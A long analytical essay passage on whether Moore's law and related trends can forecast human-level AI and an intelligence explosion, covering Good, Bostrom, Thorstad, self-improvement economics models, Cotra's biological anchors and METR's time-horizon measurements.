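Even with a perfect forecast of hardware, we could not predict when the software will be ready. Some progress is fairly regular because it adds up many people's small improvements, but some depends on an insight. In MIRI's view, computing power is fairly predictable, but AI probably needs fundamental mathematical insights, which are not. MIRI illustrates this with a story about the mathematician David Hilbert, who told an audience in the early 1920s that all of them would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see the proof of a third result. The third result was proved a few years later and Fermat's last theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when MIRI told the story in 2013.

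If a machine needs both hardware and software, it arrives when the later of the two is ready. Suppose the hardware will be ready in 2030, and the software is equally likely to be ready at any time between 2020 and 2080. The machine then has an even chance of arriving by 2050. That date stays the same if slower progress in chips delays the hardware until 2040, so a better estimate of the doubling time would not change it.

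Kurzweil tried to show that the software would not take long to develop. He argued that the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome, which he put at tens of millions of bytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so most of its structure must be repetitive. At 50 million bytes, for example, each bit would have to account for 250,000 connections. This is a good argument against the idea that every circuit is unique, but a short description isn't necessarily easy to find or understand. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem, which can be stated in one line.

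Moravec had a different reason to expect software to keep up. He observed that AI programs tended to improve as fast as researchers got access to better hardware. In comments published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he said that AI researchers had never been able to afford a supercomputer, and that John McCarthy and others in the field had not thought they needed one. If lack of computing power was holding them back, cheaper machines would let them try more ideas and find the right ones sooner, so when the software arrived would depend partly on Moore's law.

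Chess offers some support for this view. MIRI reports that at the 1989 computer chess championship, David Levy asked 43 participants when a program would beat the human world champion. Only one gave the correct year, 1997, while 28 named a later year and one said never. In 1990, Kurzweil extrapolated from two decades of steady progress in computer chess itself and was almost exactly right. For human-level AI, however, MIRI knew of no measure that was both predictable enough to extrapolate and clearly tied to the goal.

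Software can also improve faster than hardware. MIRI cites a planning problem that would have taken 82 years with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in the speedup, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. Allen and Greaves were therefore right that hardware alone does not determine when the singularity would arrive, but it could come earlier, not only later, than a forecast based on hardware.

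Human judgement has not filled this gap well. Armstrong and colleagues found that predictions of when AI would arrive varied widely, with no visible difference between experts and non-experts. They identified Moore's law as a key input to Kurzweil's forecast, but thought the forecast rested mainly on his own expertise.

### What large models changed

The success of large language models since 2020 has weakened the objection that more computing power will achieve little without a theory of the mind. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year, was similar in design to GPT-2 but had more than a hundred times as many parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It could attempt many tasks after seeing only a few examples. Later models have learned to write software and solve difficult mathematical problems. Developers built these models without first understanding human cognition, which Allen and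 Greaves had expected to be necessary. Kurzweil was right when he replied to them that much of AI had progressed without such understanding.

But besides computing power, these models required vast amounts of text, a suitable network design and effective training methods. The returns on computing power also diminish, as Walsh and Felten had argued they might. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. Doubling C reduces the error by about 3 percent, and halving the error takes about a million times as much computing power. But small reductions in this error have come with large improvements in what models can do, so the returns again depend on what one measures.

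Large models also show that AI developers can get more computing power without waiting for Moore's law. The price-performance of AI chips has recently doubled every 1.7 years, and at that rate a fixed budget would take about 11 years to buy a hundred times as much computing power. OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in about 15 months, mainly by spending more. GPT-3's success supports the inference that more computing power leads to more intelligence, but not that this happens on a fixed schedule, because the developers chose how much to spend.

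### Which objections succeed?

Critics of the fixed law only need to show that the doubling time can change or that it depends on what people do, not that growth in computing is about to stop. Allen and Greaves were right that a past rate is not a law, and Nordmann was right that the chip industry's own spending had helped Moore's law come true. The doubling time has changed since then, which confirms the objection. Someone who forecasts with a range of doubling times can accept these objections and still expect human-level AI by 2045.

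The arguments about software and the complexity brake mainly make the date of the singularity less certain. Allen and Greaves treated them as reasons to expect a delay, but faster algorithms or an early insight could also make it come sooner. Rennie's criticisms are a reason to trust Kurzweil's confidence less, but they do not show that his growth rates are wrong.

Other objections don't undermine the forecast itself. Limits on silicon don't refute a claim about all computing technologies, and slow progress in medicine or transport is little evidence about computers. The arguments against runaway self-improvement concern what happens after machines match people. If Walsh and Felten are right about that, human-level AI could still arrive on the date Kurzweil predicted. In 2016, Walsh himself estimated that superhuman AI would arrive in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056. The earliest of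 those dates is only a year after Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

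## Do arguments for an intelligence explosion depend on Moore's law?

Walsh and Felten doubted that machines would improve themselves ever faster, and their doubts didn't depend on rejecting Moore's law. Not everyone who expects an intelligence explosion relies on the law either, since growth at its usual pace would be too slow. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. An explosion requires doublings that come ever faster, so anyone who predicts one has to explain what would speed them up.

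### Good's machine that designs machines

The mathematician I. J. Good published the classic explanation of an intelligence explosion in 1965, the same year as Moore's article. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote, "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Thorstad).

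Good's argument doesn't depend on a doubling time for computing power. It doesn't even require better chips, since the improved machine could be a better program on the same computer. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but the argument doesn't rely on it.

The weak point in Good's argument is the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Walsh's imaginary machine, whose gains halve with every redesign, keeps designing better machines just as Good described, yet its intelligence levels off. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same objection to Good, that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the process can't keep up. Good therefore needed a premise about how much each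 improvement helps with the next, and Moore's law does not supply it.

### Two years, one year, six months

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996 made an argument that does have a doubling time. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes Yudkowsky's short version and calls the principle behind it "Solomonoff's law". Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems as capable as human researchers take over the work of improving computers. These systems run on the computers they improve. After two years they run twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and the intervals add up to

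2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

The first *n* doublings take 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years. The first ten, which increase speed a thousandfold, take just under four years instead of twenty. The next ten take less than a day and a half.

The same argument works if speed rises continuously. Let v be the speed of the AI researchers compared with human ones, and t the time on the calendar. In each year of their own working time, their speed grows by a fixed percentage, and they fit v years of work into each calendar year. Therefore

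dv/dt = k × v × v = kv², with k = (ln 2)/2 per year.

The solution is v = 1/(1 − kt), which becomes infinite after 1/k, or about 2.9 years. This time is shorter than four years because the researchers benefit from each gain in speed immediately instead of at the end of each doubling. If the right-hand side had v instead of v², growth would be exponential and v would be finite at every date.

Both versions of the speed argument keep the deterministic assumption that Moore's law holds at a fixed rate, but they measure that rate in researchers' time instead of calendar time. Chip researchers have always been people, for whom the two are the same, so the historical record can't show which one the law follows. If it follows researchers' time, then, as Hutter notes, Moore's law would in a sense predict its own breakdown, as an enormous acceleration in calendar time instead of the slowdown usually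 expected.

The argument also depends on researchers becoming faster, which recent chips don't readily provide. Since clock speeds levelled off, manufacturers have mostly added processors that work in parallel. Doubling the hardware may therefore give twice as many AI researchers instead of researchers who think twice as fast, and a larger group duplicates some of its work. If twice as many researchers got only 40 percent more done, the intervals would shrink more slowly and add up to about seven years instead of four.

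### Factories and experiments

Doubling a computer's speed takes physical work as well as thought. Hutter acknowledges that machines in factories would have to build the new hardware that AI systems designed. Thorstad lists other steps, including mining materials, building plants, making equipment for them and generating more electricity. Engineers must also test a new process on real wafers.

Some of these steps take as long for a fast thinker as for a slow one. The table shows how a cycle that starts at two years changes if the physical work always takes the same time and the rest, which is thinking, takes half as long in each new cycle.

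| Physical work in each cycle | First four doublings take | Ten doublings take | Doubling time approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24, 12, 6 and 3 months | 4 years | Zero |
| 6 months | 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months | 8 years | 6 months |
| 1 year | 24, 18, 15 and 13.5 months | 12 years | 1 year |

Any fixed delay in each cycle, however short, prevents computing speed from becoming infinite at a finite date. Growth becomes exponential again, with a doubling time equal to the delay. With six months of physical work in each cycle, computing speed would eventually grow a thousandfold every five years, which is still much faster than Moore's law.

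Hutter answers that the factories would improve too, because the AI systems would design better machines for making computers. If each generation cut the time for physical work by 10 percent, starting from six months, the intervals would again add up to a finite total of about eight years. But the time for physical work would have to keep shrinking towards zero, and chemical reactions and construction take some minimum time. Hutter expected the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but he thought that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the result could still look much like one.

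### Faster is not the same as more intelligent

The speed argument is about faster computers and leaves open whether the researchers ever become more intelligent. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which each machine designs a faster one. Either could happen without the other, and only the speed explosion requires hardware to keep doubling, but he thought they would work well together. If every machine needed two years of its own time to build a successor twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, then after ten generations, or just under four calendar years, the machines would be about a thousand times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

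Chalmers didn't use Moore's law to date the arrival of human-level AI. He allowed centuries for it, because he considered software a bigger obstacle than hardware and thought extrapolations of hardware were a poor guide. His argument for the explosion relied on the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he called the proportionality thesis. He supported it with the example of Turing, whose designs were far more important than an average person's. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but still unable to design a computer.

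Hutter took the distinction between speed and intelligence further. If someone speeds up a simulated society together with its surroundings, its members notice no change except that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see faster activity, but it need not be more intelligent. There may also be a ceiling on intelligence. In noughts and crosses, no player can do better than the perfect strategy, however fast they think. Hutter doubted that people are close to such a ceiling in the real world, though he could not rule it out.

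Yudkowsky separated the arguments in another way. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), he distinguished the following:

- *Accelerating change*, Kurzweil's view, holds that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can calculate when it will reach a given level.
- The *event horizon*, Vinge's view, holds that people cannot predict what happens once minds more intelligent than theirs exist.
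- The *intelligence explosion*, Good's view, holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop.

Of the three views, only accelerating change needs a trend that holds at a known rate. Vinge used the hardware trend to say when superhuman machines would arrive, but his claim about what people could predict afterwards would be the same if they arrived a century later. Yudkowsky pointed out that anyone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong versions of the other two views. Such a forecaster claims to predict what superhuman minds will do and assumes they will improve computers no faster than people did. Kurzweil's forecasts for the years after his singularity have this problem.

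Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, notes that writers disagree about which quantity is supposed to accelerate. For Good it is intelligence, and for Kurzweil it is the number of calculations that a fixed sum buys. Evidence that chip prices are falling more slowly therefore counts directly against Kurzweil's claim but has little bearing on Good's.

### Does the rising cost of Moore's law count against an explosion?

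One influential argument for an explosion uses Moore's law as evidence of how hard it is to improve a machine. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposed that a system had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which he considered roughly in line with Moore's law and improvements in software. If the system's intelligence, I, grew in proportion to itself while effort stayed the same, recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/I. Once the system does its own design work, effort also grows in proportion to I, and the rate of change becomes I × I, or I², which is the same equation as in the speed argument.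 Thorstad calculates that intelligence in Bostrom's model first doubles after seven and a half months and becomes infinite after a year and a half, days after passing a thousand times its starting level.

This argument depends on the deterministic version of Moore's law, because it assumes that constant effort produced the past trend. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant. He cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling chip density takes 18 times as much research as it did in the early 1970s, and he expects AI research to become harder in the same way. He compares it to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A better angler will catch more, but the remaining fish are still the hardest to catch.

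The 18-fold increase weakens Bostrom's equation less than Thorstad suggests. Bloom and colleagues measured the effort needed for each *doubling*, but Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional *unit*. Chip density grew about three-millionfold over the period, so a doubling at the end added millions of times as much density as one at the start, for 18 times the effort. The effort per unit therefore fell enormously. If hardware capacity stands in for intelligence, correcting Bostrom's assumption changes the rate of growth from I² to about I^1.8, which still reaches infinity in a finite time. The speed argument also holds after the correction. If each doubling takes 14 percent more work than the last, as the figures for chips imply, but the researchers are twice as fast each time, the intervals add up to about 4.7 years instead of four. The work would have to double each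 time to prevent the explosion.

This calculation generously assumes that faster thinking could supply all the research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured, although that effort includes spending on equipment. It also treats hardware capacity as a measure of intelligence, and Thorstad has a better objection to that. The number of transistors in leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only roughly linear gains in performance. If intelligence is measured by performance on such tasks, computers have improved steadily while the effort required has grown rapidly, and Bostrom's equation gives no explosion. Thorstad's case therefore depends mostly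 on how one measures intelligence.

One commenter on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper, argued that the best case for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a scale of intelligence. If investment in AI lowers the price of a year's worth of research quickly enough, the amount of research can grow faster than the problems get harder. AI systems could then supply many times more intellectual work than people do, even without godlike minds. This version of the argument depends on something economists can try to measure, and Thorstad's objection about transistors and intelligence doesn't apply to it.

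The same commenter questioned whether the claim of accelerating growth is extraordinary, since some economic historians find that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run. Thorstad's paper includes a cautionary example of such a curve, which researchers fitted to world population in 1960. It implied an infinite population by 2026, whereas the actual figure is a little over eight billion.

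In another exchange, a commenter saw no reason why an explosion should need more than a few days of acceleration. The reply was that a short burst of growth might have impressive results without a complete break in history, as population growth did between 1800 and 2000. For example, if a singularity requires machines a thousand times as intelligent as people, the burst has to include about ten doublings.

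### Can better software keep the loop going?

In 2012, Hutter thought an intelligence explosion seemed implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. Several economists and AI researchers have since studied that case. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concentrate on software because an AI company can put an improved system to work on further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. The objection about factories therefore mostly doesn't apply to software. If better software lets the same chips do twice as much research, the company has in effect doubled its research staff without buying more chips.

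Whether AI research on software speeds itself up depends on the *returns to research effort*, or r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If AI systems do all the research, progress speeds up only when r is above 1. If r is 2, doubling the research makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips can do four times as much research. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by only 41 percent, which is too little to double the research again, and progress slows down. Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, but r for chips was about 5, since density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times.

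The estimates for software are lower and less certain. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, uses an earlier estimate of about 1.25, from fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed AI research down, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

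AI systems don't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues worked out a condition that also applies to partial automation. They call the result *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress keeps speeding up without more people or more computing power. It requires

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

They measured capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. From past models they estimated that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They put the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year. Research effort therefore has to double for every 4.5 points gained, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

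The best figure Cunningham and colleagues could find for the actual effect was about 9 percent a point. It is based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that its Claude models had made them four times as productive, and on the models' gain of 16 points since early 2025, when the company released its first coding agent. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only 48 percent, and the loop dies out. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold estimate was very likely too high, so the true effect is probably weaker, but they also thought the effect was growing.

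Their conclusion depends on the return to research. With a return of 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold falls to about 8 percent a point, just under the estimated effect of 9 percent. But if the engineers had become only twice as productive, the effect would be about 4 percent, below the threshold for either value of the return. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

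### The limits of a fixed supply of computing power

A single figure for research productivity can hide a bottleneck. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, from efficiency, the amount of work they do per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. He derives a rate of return for each, comparable to r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1.

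Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so both conditions hold, though efficiency only just does. The 95 percent intervals are 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52, so either condition could fail. When he drew random values for the uncertain inputs, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

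Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power on which AI researchers run, and leaves out what they need for experiments and for training new systems, so the 49 percent is not an overall forecast. Whitfill and Wu studied the need for experiments in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If extra thinking can largely replace experiments, an explosion is possible even with fixed computing power. If it can't, an explosion with fixed computing power would require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that human researchers alone would already have caused an explosion. Their data did not settle whether thinking can replace experiments to that extent. Chan and colleagues report that an explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Training is also slow, since a run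 can take three months or more.

Rapid progress in AI wouldn't settle the matter either. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology and uses it for how many further improvements of the same size each improvement leads to. Productive researchers can make progress fast even if this number is below one, and rising difficulty can end a period in which it is above one. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples in an orchard. Some gains of this kind have a clear limit. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

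There is a more basic difficulty with the evidence on software. Researchers improved it during years in which training compute, the computing power used to train models, grew four- to fivefold annually, so nobody has observed how fast it improves when computing power stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many of the improvements work best at large scale. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

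capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. As long as A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise capability. Once A exceeds T, they add nothing until someone supplies more computing power, however many AI researchers are at work. If real algorithms behave even partly like this, estimates of r from past data are too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips.

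An explosion might then need growing hardware, though not a fixed doubling time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a wider loop in which more capable AI earns more money, its developers buy more chips, and the chips make the next systems more capable. This could work even if price-performance stopped improving, as long as revenue grew fast enough. It would also depend on people letting developers build the data centres. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

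## Do today's AI forecasts still rest on a fixed trend?

Moravec and Kurzweil used the price of computing to predict when machine intelligence would arrive, and said little about how much money a single developer would raise or whether a town would accept a data centre. Since 2020 most forecasters have tracked other quantities, mainly the computation used to train a model and the length of the tasks it can do. Both have grown several times faster than Moore's law. Better chips account for only part of that growth, so projecting it also means predicting budgets, research and company policy.

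### One growth rate becomes three

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the most influential of these forecasts in 2020. She asked when a developer could first afford to train a *transformative* model, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. To estimate how much computation the training would take, she used several *biological anchors*, quantities from nature that might be comparable. One was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. The largest was the computation performed by every nervous system in the history of evolution, nearly all of it in tiny worms. She gave most weight to anchors between these two, which were based on training a neural network comparable to a brain on tasks lasting from seconds to years.

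She then estimated when a developer could afford that much:

affordable computation = spending × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

Cotra assumed a separate growth rate for each factor. Computation per dollar would double every two and a half years. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years until it hit 1 percent of American output. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. With these rates, her median date was around 2050.

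In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole method. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He also thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that a calculation from known methods can still suggest a date by which the machines are likely, even if it can't pinpoint their arrival, because a method that needs less computation would only bring them sooner. But even that bound depends on computation continuing to get cheaper or budgets continuing to grow.

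In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Carl Shulman defended forecasting from hardware, arguing that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the labour of AI researchers by only a few. Paul Christiano gave chess as an example. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, while modern hardware would have cut that budget by far more than a factor of a thousand. Software looks much more important if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because in practice no amount of hardware brings the old programs up to that level. The importance of hardware therefore depends on the level of ability chosen as the target.

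In February 2026 Scott Alexander found in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most of the forecast had held up. He drew on a 2025 assessment by John Crox that compared Cotra's assumptions, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 update, with Epoch AI's data. Both forecasters had come close on spending and the price of computation, but they had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, they had expected *effective computation*, the product of all the factors, to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

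Alexander estimates that Cotra's model had to close a gap of about twelve powers of ten. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in almost 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year in less than 12. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 13 years, compared with 18 if all the other rates are corrected instead. Cotra's own date was later than this arithmetic implies because she assumed that budgets would stop growing faster than the economy. When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

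Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. This is an improvement of 68 percent a year, but she used a lower rate because researchers could not directly optimise for a transformative model that nobody had trained yet. Later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where plenty remains to improve, than on easy ones, and that even the original 68 percent would have been far too low.

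One objection that Alexander revisits comes from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who called Cotra's model a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander replies that this was only a background assumption, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth. The comparison is too generous, since a slower doubling time is much more likely than a meteor. But he is right that chips mattered less than Nostalgebraist thought, because spending and algorithms grew so much faster. Once budgets in the model reach their ceiling, however, chips and algorithms have to supply nearly all further growth, so a forecast of 2050 relies on Moore's law far more than a forecast of 2030 does.

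Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noticed that Cotra had given a wide range for the computation required but single values for the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve. She had thus treated those rates as fixed, although errors in them compound every year and affect the date more than errors in the computation required. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

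### Better chips or bigger budgets?

The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. The product of these two figures is 5.2, close to the fivefold total. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add, bigger budgets account for about three-quarters of the growth and better value from chips for the rest. The split is approximate because the figure for chips starts only in 2023.

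In another study, Epoch AI divided the growth by physical cause. The table gives the median estimates, with each factor's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of growth in training computation | Growth per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |

More chips and longer runs both cost money. Faster chips do too, because a new chip usually costs more than the one it replaces, so even the first row partly reflects spending. This pattern predates language models. Epoch AI also finds that training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

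Budgets cannot grow at this rate for long. If the largest training run of 2026 costs $1 billion and that figure grows 3.5-fold a year, the largest run would cost $300 billion, about 1 percent of American output, in less than five years, and as much as the country's entire output in little more than eight. Starting from $100 million would delay these dates by less than two years. Once spending can grow no faster than the economy, at 3 percent a year for example, training computation would grow about 1.5-fold a year and double every 19 months instead of every five. This slowdown could be avoided only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

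Longer training runs are also a temporary source of growth. If a run lasts three months today and run length keeps growing 1.53-fold a year, a run will last more than two years by 2031, and its developer will be using chips and methods that are long out of date.

Growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs' share of new chips will double every year. A share of 3 percent would reach nearly 100 percent after five years, unless the runs lasted longer. Some developers are still expanding faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year.

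### How METR measures a time horizon

Training computation is an input, and forecasters also want to know what it produces. The measure they use most is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, and records the average time of those who succeed. It then has an AI system attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time that a task takes a person, the curve has the form

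chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50 percent time horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length h has an even chance. With b equal to 1, a system succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can work alone for two hours, or do everything a person does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR hires know nothing about the project beforehand, like new employees, so someone familiar with the work would often need less time. The 50 percent success rate is also an average over quite different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

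The trend is usually given as a doubling time, and METR (2026) has published three, depending on where the data start. The table extends the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at each of these rates from its release in November 2025. METR first put that horizon at 289 minutes, then revised it in January 2026 to 320 minutes, which is the figure used here.

| Models included | Doubling time | One month of work (167 hours) | One year of work (2,000 hours) |
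|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |

The doubling time is shorter in recent data because progress sped up in about 2024, when developers began to train models that reason at length before they answer. A forecaster has to decide whether the new rate will last. The data since 2024 reflect the change best, but they include few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for the estimate based on them. The interval for the estimate since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Moore's followers faced the same choice between Intel's fast years and its slow ones. In AI, the choice now shifts the forecast of when a model will complete a task that takes a person a year by two and a half years.

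The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured some models. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and that of GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, mainly because of the new tasks. Because older models now had shorter horizons and newer ones had longer horizons, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed.

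### Where the tasks run out

Few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge the newest systems. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and it estimated the length of the others. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added to the chart in May 2026, was already at that limit.

Forecasts from this trend can quickly look wrong. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had by then reached about 12 hours, up from five for the previous leader. But the confidence interval for that estimate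 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. A single new point with that much uncertainty cannot show whether the trend has sped up.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler, accounts for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, an error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so it would move a forecast date by only three and a half months at the fastest doubling time and eight at the slowest. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that would change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks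 to its most capable people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are.

Equal multiples of human time may also be unequal steps in difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range between early 2023 and early 2025. Some of the rapid growth in those years may reflect this feature of the tasks. If so, trends fitted to data from 2023 onwards partly reflect a one-time gain.

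On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential growth continued on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Results were poorer on other tasks. METR's staff judged none of the new tests that models designed for AI systems useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

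### Do people read this trend as they read Moore's law?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, applied Moore's law to the price of everyday goods before METR published its chart. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades because AI had taken over most of the work of producing them. He presented this as a goal, and much of the essay is about taxing companies and land to spread the gains. But the rate comes from chips, and the essay gives no evidence that house prices could fall that fast. Ten halvings would reduce the price of a $400,000 house to about $390. In *Three Observations* (2025), he compared Moore's law with a measurable quantity, the price of using AI at a given level of ability, which he said was falling about tenfold a year.

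METR's chart now gets the kind of attention that Moore's graph once did. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep reposting it, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, but the chart tracks only the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Earlier writers generalized in a similar way when they turned a count of components into a law about computers in general.

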